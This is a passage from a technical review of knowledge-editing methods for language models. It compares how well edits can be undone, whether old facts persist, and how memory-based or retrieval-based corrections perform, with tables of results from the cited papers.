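| Unlearning (RMU) | 100, 99 | 97, 96 | 100, 100 |

The order in which changes are made can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Gradient difference, which trains the model to do worse on unwanted material while maintaining its other predictions, made edits very dependent on order. RMU, which disturbs the model's internal vectors on that material, barely affected edits. The best order also varied between compression methods. Compressing first usually worked better with pruning and AWQ, while editing first worked better with GPTQ.

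"Compress first" usually means compressing the model twice. Most compressed models have to be decompressed before an edit, so Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed them again afterward.

As with repeated edits, the problem was hard to detect with a general test. The order in which Wanda and MEMIT were applied changed edit success by 24 points but made practically no difference to the MMLU score. Compression also made unlearning harder in many cases. Most trends were similar in two other models, but the trends for editing and compression varied more.

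### Version control for weights

*Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) describes the version-control tool that grew out of Raffel's proposal for community-built models. Ordinary Git extensions for large files treat a model as a single block of data, so they store a full copy after every change and can only report a conflict if two people have changed the model. Git-Theta divides the model into *parameter groups*, such as individual weight matrices, and tracks each one separately.

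Git-Theta stores only what changed, so a LoRA update to a three-billion-weight model took 0.27 GB instead of 11.4 GB. It can list the matrices that differ between two versions and restore an earlier version. If two people change different matrices, it combines their changes automatically. If they change the same matrix, it reports a conflict and lets the user keep either version, average the two, or go back to the common original.

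These conflict reports are a poor guide to whether weight edits can be combined. Two ROME edits to GPT-2 XL both change the same matrix in layer 18, so Git-Theta would report a conflict even if their keys were at right angles, which would allow the edits to be added. None of the four built-in choices adds them, and averaging would give each edit only half of its intended change. But two edits in different layers would merge without a warning, although the edit in the earlier layer alters the keys in the later one.

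Git also doesn't check whether merged code works, and changes on different lines can break a program when combined. Programmers catch many such problems by running tests after a merge. Git-Theta compares weights and doesn't check the merged model's behavior. Kandpal and colleagues point out that finding every change in a model's output would in the worst case require evaluating it on all possible data.

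A merge tool could give a better warning for ROME edits. Once $C$ is known, the tool could recover the direction of each edit's key from the row vector in its rank-one change. It could then calculate the overlap between two edits from the weight changes alone and, if the keys differ enough, compute the joint solution. Git-Theta accepts plug-ins for new merge methods, so developers could add this check without rebuilding it.

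## Can an edit be undone, and is the old fact gone?

Swapping the two lines of the Eiffel Tower patch reverts it. While the patch is applied, the table no longer lists the tower under Paris. Anyone who saved the change to the weights can also undo a single weight edit, but the old fact may still be somewhere in the model while the edit is in place.

### Subtracting a saved change

A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL can be stored as 8,000 numbers. Subtracting the edit from the changed matrix restores the original apart from rounding errors, and restoring a saved copy of the original matrix avoids even those. Undoing the edit also removes all its side effects.

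A sequence of edits is harder to undo selectively. In the earlier example of two combined edits, the tower's key $k_1$ and the Louvre's key $k_2$ have length 1 and overlap by 0.3, and the edits require the changes in output $r_1$ and $r_2$. The tower edit also shifts the Louvre's output by $0.3\,r_1$. If the Louvre edit comes second, it corrects for this shift:

$$W_2 = W + r_1k_1^T + (r_2 - 0.3\,r_1)\,k_2^T$$

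The Louvre's key now returns exactly the intended value $v_2^*$. But if someone later subtracts the tower edit, the correction stays behind:

$$(W_2 - r_1k_1^T)\,k_2 = v_2^* - 0.3\,r_1$$

Suppose one edit had moved the tower from Paris to Rome and a later one had moved the Louvre from Paris to Berlin. Removing the tower edit changes the Louvre's scores for Paris, Rome and Berlin from $(0, 0, 7)$ to $(2.1, -2.1, 7)$, so Berlin still scores highest. But suppose four earlier edits had moved landmarks from Paris to Rome, and each landmark had this same overlap with the Louvre but none with the other three. Removing all four edits would give $(8.4, -8.4, 7)$, and the model would place the Louvre in Paris again.

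Undoing edits in reverse order avoids the problem, because each subtraction returns the model to an earlier state. To remove an old edit and keep the later ones, the editor has to restore the model from before the old edit and recompute each later one. The batch-equivalent rule makes this simpler, because the editor can drop one edit's terms from its two running sums and solve again.

*OneEdit* (2024) describes a system that saves the change for each edit and removes it before correcting the same fact again, because ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning leave residues when they overwrite a fact repeatedly. The paper calls this removal perfect, but with ROME-style edits that is true only if no later edit has an overlapping key. (Edits kept apart from the original weights, as in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026), can be deleted one at a time without disturbing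 the others.)

Unlike reverting an edit, editing a fact back to its old answer can leave the model changed. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a test called Round-Edit, which changes an answer, changes it back and compares the result with the original model. The test matters most for questions with several correct answers, such as "What is a book by Kafka?" Most editing methods make the other correct answers less likely, and restoring one title doesn't necessarily restore the others.

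### Undoing edits without the original weights

Someone who downloads an edited model may have neither the original weights nor a list of the edits. Youssef and colleagues trained a decoder to identify the new answer from a ROME-edited matrix and also tried it on other editing methods. The decoder was correct for over 99 percent of MEND edits and, in Qwen2.5-7B, 91 percent of MEMIT edits, but for less than 3 percent of AlphaEdit edits. They think AlphaEdit makes the new answer less prominent in the weights.

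They also found a way to undo edits that requires no training. It splits the edited matrix into singular directions and removes those with the largest singular values, where a prominent new answer is likely to be. The best results for single ROME edits, in percent, were:

| Model | Directions removed | Original next token returns | New answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
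| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

In some cases the new answer disappeared but the original didn't return. The earlier example with two-number keys shows how this can happen. After the ROME edit, the matrix's dominant direction stands for Rome. Removing it leaves a matrix that returns $(0, 0)$ for the tower, which is neither Rome nor Paris. In a real model, other layers may still supply Paris.

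AlphaEdit edits are spread over many more directions. In Llama 3, Youssef and colleagues had to remove 2,162 of the 4,096 directions in each edited matrix to bring back 64 percent of the original outputs. Since so many outputs survive the loss of half the directions, they seem to depend largely on other weights. However, the score only compares the next token, which often isn't the fact. When prompted for where the pilot Charles Nungesser was from, the original Llama 3 continued with "the United States", so restoring just "the" would count as a success.

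This method removes every edit in the matrix, good or bad. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to undo only chosen edits. Their method learns which entries of the dominant directions matter for those edits and shrinks them. For comparison, they used AlphaEdit to edit the same facts back. In both cases, the target was the output of the model with its dominant directions removed, since the original model was supposed to be unavailable. The table shows the results of undoing 50 of 100 edits in Llama 3 8B, as the percentage of prompts with the desired next token:

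| Edits made with | Dataset | Undone facts match the original model: shrinking, editing back | Other edits unchanged: shrinking, editing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | CounterFact | 76, 76 | 84, 91 |
| ROME | zsRE | 73, 61 | 87, 86 |
| MEMIT | CounterFact | 59, 59 | 55, 77 |
| MEMIT | zsRE | 47, 38 | 49, 47 |

Jiang and colleagues emphasize that their method preserves the remaining edits better, which is true on zsRE but not on CounterFact. With MEMIT, either method could disturb about half of the edits it was supposed to keep. Undoing a single edit was much easier, and in that case editing back usually left over 95 percent of the others unchanged. A developer who has kept the original weights and a list of edits can instead start from those weights and remake the 50 edits worth keeping.

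### Writing one answer and choosing another

An edit that is still in place can also leave the old answer available. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* tested whether an edited model that writes the new answer also chooses it over the old one. The researchers recorded Llama-3-8B-Instruct's original answers to 1,000 zsRE questions, then edited in the dataset's answers. For example, the unedited model said that "Aubert" discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit changed this to John Russell Hind. They then gave the edited model both answers as options and told it to reply with a letter. In one version, it could also choose "uncertain".

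They used AlphaEdit and two methods that work from gradients: UltraEdit and RLEdit, which trains an auxiliary network by reinforcement learning. In some tests, short passages preceded the question and supported the old answer, the new one, or a third answer that wasn't among the options. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model wrote or chose the new answer:

| Model | Writes it | Chooses it, no passage | Passage for old answer | Passage for new answer | Passage for third answer |
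|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

If both scores cover the same questions, the model edited with RLEdit must have written the new answer but not chosen it on at least 30 percent of them. The researchers call this surface compliance. RLEdit made the new answer about 3,500 times as probable as the old one on a typical question, so even a large shift in probability did not carry over to multiple choice. The paper's text says RLEdit and UltraEdit scored below the unedited model, but by these scores they were slightly above it.

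AlphaEdit is a clear exception, since the model it edited chose the new answer as often as it wrote it. So changing weights doesn't always cause surface compliance. However, AlphaEdit also disturbed unrelated answers the most.

One passage in favor of the old answer reduced AlphaEdit's score from 79.4 to 5.9 percent. This doesn't prove that the old fact remained in the model, because passages also strongly affected the unedited model's answers, and the model itself had written the ones for the old answer. But given the same passages, the edited model gave the new answer less often than the unedited model did. Editing therefore seems to have made the model's answers easier to change, as Anand found with MEMIT.

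When the passage supported a third answer, edited models chose "uncertain" more often. The researchers call this "cognitive deadlock", but "uncertain" is a reasonable reply when the passage's answer isn't on the list.

### Changing the same fact three times

The researchers then edited the same 1,000 facts twice more. The second round replaced the new answers with false ones, and the third restored the answers from the first. The scores show how often the model chose the answer that the latest round had put in:

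| Method | First round | Second round (false answers) | Third round (first answers again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

No method got back to its first-round score. The researchers conclude that repeated edits leave residues that permanently make a model's memory less reversible. "Permanently" is too strong, because subtracting the saved changes in reverse order would still restore the original weights. The experiment shows only that *overwriting* a fact gets harder. Some of the loss may also be general damage, since the third-round model had been through 3,000 edits. Editing 2,000 unrelated facts first would have been a useful control.

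A cause specific to AlphaEdit may be that it protects the keys of earlier edits, including the nearly identical key of the fact it is editing again. If AlphaEdit keeps the keys from all rounds and the penalty on large changes is negligible, the second edit makes only half of its intended change and the third only a third. The final value is then two-thirds the right answer and one-third the false one.

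### Is multiple choice a better measure of belief?

Multiple choice has one advantage: it shows the model the old answer, so an edit can't succeed just by making one continuation very likely. But the format is unreliable. Even the unedited model, given no passage, chose the dataset's answer over its own a third of the time. AlphaEdit's new facts held up better by this measure than the model's original ones, although it probably helped that the new answers were mostly true.

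Small changes to the test also changed the scores. Across several wordings, the unedited model chose the dataset's answer about 40 percent of the time with two options and about 50 percent with "uncertain" as a third, although an extra option should not make an existing one more popular. An irrelevant passage cut the score from 33.7 to 17.6 percent. These differences are larger than RLEdit's and UltraEdit's gains over the unedited model.

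Test results can also depend on how the tester reads the model's answer. Many tests use only the probability of each answer letter as the first token. Wang, Ma and colleagues found in *My Answer is C* (2024) that this often disagrees with the model's written answer, even when the prompt forces the model to start with a letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is the word "A" and not a choice of option A. In *Look at the Text* (2024), one Gemma model scored 30.2 percent on MMLU by first token and 50.8 percent by its written answers, while a Mistral model scored about 53 percent either way.

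An edit that passes both multiple-choice and free-answer tests is more convincing than one that passes only one, though multiple choice isn't a better measure of belief than free answers. *Believe It or Not* uses a broader measure, *belief depth*, which includes whether the model applies a new fact in related contexts. Locate-and-edit methods failed to implant facts deeply, but training on many synthetic documents that assumed the fact often succeeded. Even with this training, facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

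### What remains of the old fact

ROME overwrites the old association in the layer it edits, where the Eiffel Tower's key now returns the new value. Any remaining link to Paris must be in other weights, or in parts of the new value that the search had no reason to change. Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than erase it. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answers an average probability of 87 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for the original answers before editing. A signal that strong can mask an old fact that is still stored, which would explain why switching off the weights that edits share reversed most of the edits.

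Edited models can also return to the old answer under certain prompts, which *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls "superficial editing". *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) reported recovering supposedly deleted facts from edited GPT-J models in 38 percent of attempts. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), Baser, Yeo and colleagues recovered the original model's prediction for about 80 percent of edited facts, across five editing methods and three models.

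An edit that stops the old answer from appearing in ordinary use may be enough to correct a mistake, but it isn't enough to remove private information. Programmers have a similar problem when they commit a password by accident, because deleting it from the file leaves it in Git's history. But they can search the history and purge it, whereas nobody has a complete list of the weights that contribute to a fact.

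Baser and colleagues acknowledge that recovering an old answer doesn't prove the model had stored it intact. A model might guess from the name alone that Danielle Darrieux spoke French. Their technique also raised the share of correct answers in unedited models from 35.8 to 55.1 percent, so part of its effect may come from helping models recall or guess facts in general. Applying it to a model that had never encountered the facts would show how many of the recovered answers were guesses.

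## Do corrections stored outside the original weights work better?

An engineer who couldn't change the travel program could put a small filter in front of it. The filter would hold a list of corrections, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", answer the questions they cover, and pass everything else to the program. Several methods do much the same for language models. They leave the original weights unchanged, so users can add or delete a correction without disturbing the others.

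The difficulty is deciding which questions a correction covers. If the correction places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the answer to "Where should I fly to see the Eiffel Tower?" should change to Rome, while the answer to "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" should stay the same.

### Corrections kept as text

The simplest place for a correction is the prompt. If every prompt begins with the sentence about Rome, the model has to infer that it affects the answer about the flight but not the one about the height. On RippleEdits, capable models did this better than models edited with ROME. But the list of corrections keeps growing and would eventually be too long for a prompt.

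Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, therefore keep the corrections in a separate store. In their method, SERAC, a classifier estimates the probability that each stored correction applies to the user's question. If the highest-scoring correction reaches at least 0.5, a second language model, the counterfactual model, answers the question using that correction. Otherwise the original model answers. For the tower correction, the flight question should score above 0.5 and the height question should score below it.

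Because the two parts are separate, Mitchell and colleagues could measure how often each one was right. These are their results for question answering, in percent:

| Type of question | Classifier | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by a correction, easy | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| Covered, but needs some reasoning | 85.5 | 98.7 |
| Not covered, easy | 99.6 | 12.3 |
| Not covered, but similar to a correction | 96.7 | 4.2 |

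When given the right correction, the counterfactual model almost always applied it properly. Most errors came from the classifier, which missed about one in seven questions that needed some reasoning, such as "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" after a correction naming Boris Johnson. Questions sent to the counterfactual model by mistake nearly always got a wrong answer, as the last two rows show. In a fact-checking task, the classifier correctly identified only 70.6 percent of the claims that were similar to corrected ones but not covered by any correction.

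*Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) proposed Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which needs no extra training. A search program picks the stored sentences most similar to the question. The language model must then return the one that best matches what the question asks, or reply that there is no relevant fact. If it returns a sentence, it is then prompted to answer using that "Updated Fact". Otherwise, it gets the question alone.

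Both tower questions would probably retrieve the sentence about Rome, since both name the tower. A study by He and colleagues found that questions about another property of the same subject were very similar to the stored facts, so a similarity cutoff can't reliably exclude the height question. SCR depends on the model to reject the sentence in the second step.

### Components that switch on for matching questions

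Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, store corrections as vectors. GRACE attaches a table to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key $k_i$ (the vector that entered the layer at the end of the edit prompt), a value $v_i$ that makes the model give the new answer, and a radius $\epsilon_i$. For a new question, GRACE finds the nearest key and applies the rule

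$$h^{(l)} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|h^{(l-1)} - k_i\| < \epsilon_i \\ f^{(l)}(h^{(l-1)}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f^{(l)}$ is the layer's normal computation. If the original edit prompt was "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", the flight question produces a different vector. Unless this vector falls within the radius, the user still gets Paris.

GRACE's edits usually don't apply to reworded questions. A study by He and colleagues found that GRACE's standard radius was too small for these questions, and that enlarging it to 15 helped very little. GRACE's sensitivity to the exact vector probably also explains why putting an instruction before the question disabled most of its edits in tests by Yang and colleagues.

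WISE, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, copies one layer's $W_{proj}$ matrix and trains the corrections into the copy, $W'$. To choose between the two matrices, it measures how much their outputs differ for the current activations $a$:

$$\text{score} = \|W'a - Wa\|$$

WISE uses the copy if this score is higher than the lowest score among the edits. Training raises the score for edited prompts and lowers it for unrelated text. In Wang and colleagues' own tests with 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2, WISE scored 77 percent for efficacy and 72 percent for paraphrases, while GRACE scored 93 and 8 percent. Both had perfect specificity. But when He and colleagues tested WISE on Llama 2, it sent only about 30 percent of tokens to the right matrix.

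Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, published in September 2026, call the choice of when to apply a correction the *address problem*. ROME has a kind of address too, in the row vector $C^{-1}k^*$, but nobody trains it to tell rewordings from neighboring facts. ALOE gives each correction a trained address and a separate vector $u_i$ that carries the new fact:

$$F(h) = Wh + \sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i$$

The gate $g_i$ is between 0 and 1, and is exactly zero unless the layer's input $h$ points closely enough in the direction of the address. It is trained to open for rewordings and to stay closed for prompts with the same subject but another relation, like the height question.

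Across three models and three datasets, ALOE's efficacy was at least 95.5 percent and its specificity at least 98.1 percent, but its paraphrase scores were only 21.7 to 47.2 percent. In Llama 3.1, the gates opened to 0.86 on average for the original requests but 0.057 for rewordings, so the model would quite possibly still answer the flight question with Paris. In the same model, AlphaEdit scored 90.1 percent on zsRE paraphrases but 52.7 percent on specificity.

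### Weight edits compared with SCR

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared eleven methods, including SCR, whose three developers are all part of the team. They edited Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They repeated some tests on Llama 2 13B and Qwen3-14B. The edits came from zsRE, from a set of invented facts about popular subjects, and from ELKEN, a dataset of events that each involve several facts.

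The models wrote their own answers, without teacher forcing. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer, and agreed with human judges in 96 percent of 250 sampled cases. Ren and colleagues scored efficacy, paraphrases, specificity and portability, which covers other names for the subject, reversed relations and further reasoning. The results for the DeepSeek model after a sequence of zsRE edits were, in percent:

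| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.6 |
| WISE | 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| GRACE | 38 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The specificity score measures how many answers agree with the dataset. SCR scored 15.5 percent, the same as the unedited model. AlphaEdit scored 8 percent, so the model lost about half of the correct answers it gave before editing.

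Accumulated damage doesn't explain AlphaEdit's low efficacy here, because single edits did no better (43 percent). Part of the problem is that a reasoning model's reasoning can lead it away from the edited answer, either back to the old fact or to an invented one. One edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The edited model began with "Hornax", then treated it as the name of the star and gave the true answer, Hercules. Another edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles. The model began with "Dagobert?", then wrote "Wait, no" and answered Clovis I, which is also wrong (in Greek myth, the father is Oedipus). Ren and colleagues illustrate these failures with four cases and don't report how common each kind is.

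SCR also did best on general-purpose models. On the full zsRE set, Llama 3.1 scored 84.4 percent for efficacy and 46.4 percent for portability with SCR, compared with 69.5 and 8.6 percent with AlphaEdit. Li and colleagues report 99.4 percent efficacy for AlphaEdit on the same model and dataset. They used AlphaEdit's published settings, which may mean batches of 100, while Ren and colleagues made the edits one at a time. The ELKEN comparison somewhat favors SCR because it received the original description of each event, while the weight-editing methods received separate facts that GPT-4o had extracted.

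SCR has an advantage in all these tests because the model has the new fact in its prompt when it answers. Ren and colleagues therefore also tested edited models with SCR. The AlphaEdit version of Llama 3.1 then scored 81.9 percent for efficacy but only 26.8 percent for portability. Editing the weights first thus made the model worse at reasoning from a retrieved fact, much as Anand found that edits harmed its judgment of documents.

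Ren and colleagues conclude that weight edits consistently damage a model's core abilities, but their results for AlphaEdit are less clear-cut. The DeepSeek model averaged 53.5 percent on five sets of mathematics problems before editing and 53.1 percent after 100 edits with AlphaEdit, while ROME reduced the average to zero.

### A theory of why small edits do large damage

Ren and colleagues suggest that edits do harm by disturbing directions that a model hardly uses. They collect the hidden vectors from $n$ texts and split them into singular directions $u_k$ with singular values $\sigma_k$. The typical size of the model's signal along a direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts a hidden vector by $\Delta h$, the shift relative to that signal is

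$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|u_k^T\Delta h|}{\sigma_k}$$

The same shift therefore matters more in a weak direction. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1, measured on 100,000 texts, the largest singular value was about 4,900 and the smallest about 0.00004. A shift of 0.01 would be less than a thousandth of the usual signal along the strongest direction, but about 80,000 times the usual signal along the weakest. If repeated edits all push in the same direction, the relative shift grows in proportion to the number of edits.

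The theory assumes that the model's signals are very unevenly distributed over the directions, that a single edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay roughly the same from one edit to the next. Measurements support the first assumption, but the weak directions, which matter most to the theory, shifted rapidly during repeated editing. Ren and colleagues call their framework "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory".

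A large relative shift does not necessarily harm the model, because a direction with almost no signal may carry nothing the model uses. In most of the layers measured after a single AlphaEdit edit to the DeepSeek model, the shift exceeded the usual signal in 4,095 of 4,096 directions. The model's mathematics scores still held up after 100 edits.

The measurements are also puzzling because the average shift from a single edit at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 was 1.79, and the largest was 3.92, for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit alike. Three different weight changes are unlikely to have exactly the same effect, so these figures may partly reflect something else, such as numerical differences between runs. For ROME and MEMIT, larger relative shifts went along with lower efficacy and specificity. But as edits accumulate, shifts would grow and both scores would fall even if neither change caused the other.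 For AlphaEdit, the correlations were mostly weak.

### The costs of outside storage

SCR adds computation to every question. With Llama 3.1, an answer took about 1.7 seconds with SCR and 0.8 with AlphaEdit, but adding a fact to the store took practically no time, while each AlphaEdit edit took 14 seconds. GRACE made a small question-answering model 1.32 times slower. The slowdown didn't get worse as the table grew to about 4,500 entries, which Hartvigsen and colleagues attribute to comparing the question with all the keys at once. With ALOE, both storage and computation grow in proportion to the number of edits.

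A larger store also makes it harder to find the right correction. SCR's efficacy in Llama 3.1 fell from 97 percent with 10 stored facts to 84.8 percent with 1,000, and 1,000 facts is still very few for a system meant to keep a model up to date. Mitchell and colleagues note that a store could grow without limit. They suggest periodically training a new copy of the model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the store, which would put the corrections back into weights.

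SCR sometimes applied corrections where they didn't belong. On the invented facts about popular subjects, Llama 2's specificity fell from 29.7 to 11.6 percent, probably because many of those questions closely resemble the stored facts. Llama 3.1 lost less than two points, so it may have been better at rejecting irrelevant sentences. In a stricter check that compared answers word for word after a sequence of edits, SCR left only 46 percent of unrelated answers unchanged, while GRACE left all of them unchanged. Some of SCR's changes may have been harmless rewording.

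Anyone who runs the model without the store will still be told that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Outside storage is therefore also unsuitable for removing private information from a model that others can download. Storing a fact outside the weights also doesn't ensure that the model will update answers that depend on it. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, a GRACE edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, but doesn't update its answer about the one before it. Even SCR answered fewer than half of the portability questions on zsRE correctly.

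None of the six papers discussed in this section reports a developer using locate-and-edit methods in a deployed model.

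## Are the failures inherent or faults of present methods?

Weight editing is worth improving only if its failures can be fixed. Some researchers think they can't be, because of how networks store facts. Others blame poorly designed methods, and a third group would rather build models whose knowledge is easier to change.

### The case for inherent limits

A model stores more facts than one layer has independent directions, so a change meant for one fact can affect others. The editing method also searches for a minimal change that produces the new answer, which may have little to do with meaning. Liu and colleagues call this conflict "intrinsic to the paradigm itself". They point out that the search rewards a new answer such as "English" where it should appear but gives no guidance on where it shouldn't.

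Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), also presents a theorem that an edit can't be both local and general if a model's features overlap. Guo adds that other architectures may avoid this limit and that editing can still be useful. Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems, including the more basic question of whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

The overlap exists, but Hu and colleagues found it close to zero for most pairs of facts, so a proof that edits can't be perfect gives little indication of how bad they must be. The one-sided search looks more like a design choice. An editor can add prompts on which the new answer would be wrong, and MEND, SADR and ALOE all include some protection of this kind. It has only partly helped so far, and with SADR and ALOE, edits also worked less well on paraphrases. This is evidence of a trade-off that is hard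 to avoid, though nobody has shown that a search with enough counterexamples must fail.

Ren and colleagues' theory that small edits do harm along directions a model hardly uses is less convincing as a general limit. They found that the hidden vectors of Llama 3.1 8B effectively use 76 to 80 percent of the available directions in the measured layers from 5 to 25, and 25 percent in the last layer. Editing methods usually change early or middle layers. Random noise should also disturb the little-used directions, but Qwen2.5-7B barely changed when Anand added noise of the same size as the edits. The harm therefore seems to depend on the structure of the edits, which a better method could change.

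### The case for engineering faults

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* argues the opposite, pointing to a fault in how researchers had applied fine-tuning. They trained on each edit until the model had memorized it, then moved on and never returned to it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times. After 1,000 zsRE edits made to Llama 3 8B one at a time, only 51 percent of the first 200 still worked, compared with 96 percent of the last 200. Repeated passes over the whole set raised every group of 200 to at least 97 percent.

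The table shows what this one correction did for a standard fine-tuning method (FT-M), in percent:

| Model | zsRE efficacy | zsRE paraphrase | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 80.0 → 99.9 | 52.6 → 75.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 59.7 → 99.9 | 25.6 → 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 67.7 → 99.9 | 25.6 → 35.4 |

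General abilities still declined until the researchers also averaged the gradients of several edits at each step. This result, the bug in ROME, and the remedies for growing weights are strong evidence that much of the collapse came from fixable faults.

The repair, however, requires the editor to train again on every correction so far, either after each new one or after a few have accumulated. This is closer to rebuilding a program from its full list of changes than to applying a patch.

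Choosing where to edit also involves a trade-off. The researchers tried fine-tuning 160 different places in Llama 3, and nearly all gave almost perfect efficacy. But edits to early layers carried over best to paraphrases, while edits to later layers best preserved general abilities. Changing larger parts of a layer helped with paraphrases but did more harm. The researchers gave priority to general abilities because more varied training text can improve paraphrase scores. No comparable fix yet reliably updates the facts that follow from an edit.

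### Models with addressable memory

An ordinary MLP layer activates a large share of its key-value pairs for every input. A *memory layer* replaces it with a much larger table, of which each token reads only a few entries. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, a paper from Meta, describe the basic version:

$$I = \text{top-}k(Kq), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(K_I\,q), \qquad y = s\,V_I$$

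The layer computes a query $q$ from the token's vector and finds the $k$ keys that match it best. It returns the average of their values, weighted by how well each key matches. Training sets the keys $K$ and the values $V$. Comparing the query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer splits the query in half and compares each half with 1,024 half-keys. Each pair of half-keys stands for one entry, for a total of about a million.

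Berges and colleagues designed memory layers to store information using little computation, rather than to make editing easier. A model with 1.3 billion weights, plus 128 billion in its memory layers, approached the factual accuracy of Llama 2 7B, which had taken ten times as much computation to train. Replacing more than three MLP layers with memory layers made models worse, so a network seems to need both kinds.

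Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, also from Meta, used such a table for updates. Their model had 1.3 billion weights before they replaced one MLP layer with a million-entry memory. For each batch of training text, they counted how often the model read each entry $i$, written $c(i)$, and computed a score:

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

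Here $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches in which the model read entry $i$. An entry read in every batch scores zero, however often the model reads it in the new text. The method then trains only the highest-scoring entries (500 were enough for single facts).

Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 quiz facts in sequence and tested them on Natural Questions, which covers other facts. The score fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning, 71 percent after LoRA and 11 percent after sparse memory fine-tuning. The comparison isn't entirely even, because each method used the training algorithm that suited it best. When LoRA used the same algorithm as sparse memory fine-tuning, its Natural Questions score fell only from about 0.14 to 0.09, but it also learned less of the new material (0.58, compared with over 0.7).

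The table alone doesn't prevent forgetting. When Lin and colleagues trained every entry that the new text touched, the model again forgot much more. Each fact also involves many entries. A question typically shared 100 to 500 entries with all the rewordings of its fact, though in three examples training 25 to 100 was enough for the right answer.

Two follow-ups by the same four researchers added memory layers to an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, found less forgetting than with full fine-tuning but didn't test LoRA. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, did, with questions from medical exams as the new material:

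| Method | Medical questions | TriviaQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory beside the MLP layers | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Sparse memory instead of three MLP layers | 35.4 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

The best-preserved model also learned only about half as much as the one trained with LoRA. Stopping LoRA once it reached 36.9 percent would show how much of the advantage comes from the memory and how much from learning less. The study is small, with one model and 1,000 questions per test. Gupta and colleagues describe it as work in progress.

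### Editing a table of phrases

In a newer design called *conditional memory*, addresses are more readable because the model looks up short strings of tokens, such as "the Eiffel Tower", in a table of trained vectors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both use this kind of design. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote facts into such a table in another model, LongCat-Flash-Lite.

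As in MEMIT, their method first finds the change it needs at the subject's last token. It then solves a least-squares problem to divide this change among the table's entries. Because the words before the name affect which entries the model reads, the method first has the model reword the request in several ways. It also penalizes changes to entries for short or common strings, which many other texts use. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the scores were:

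| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit (writes to MLP layers) | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
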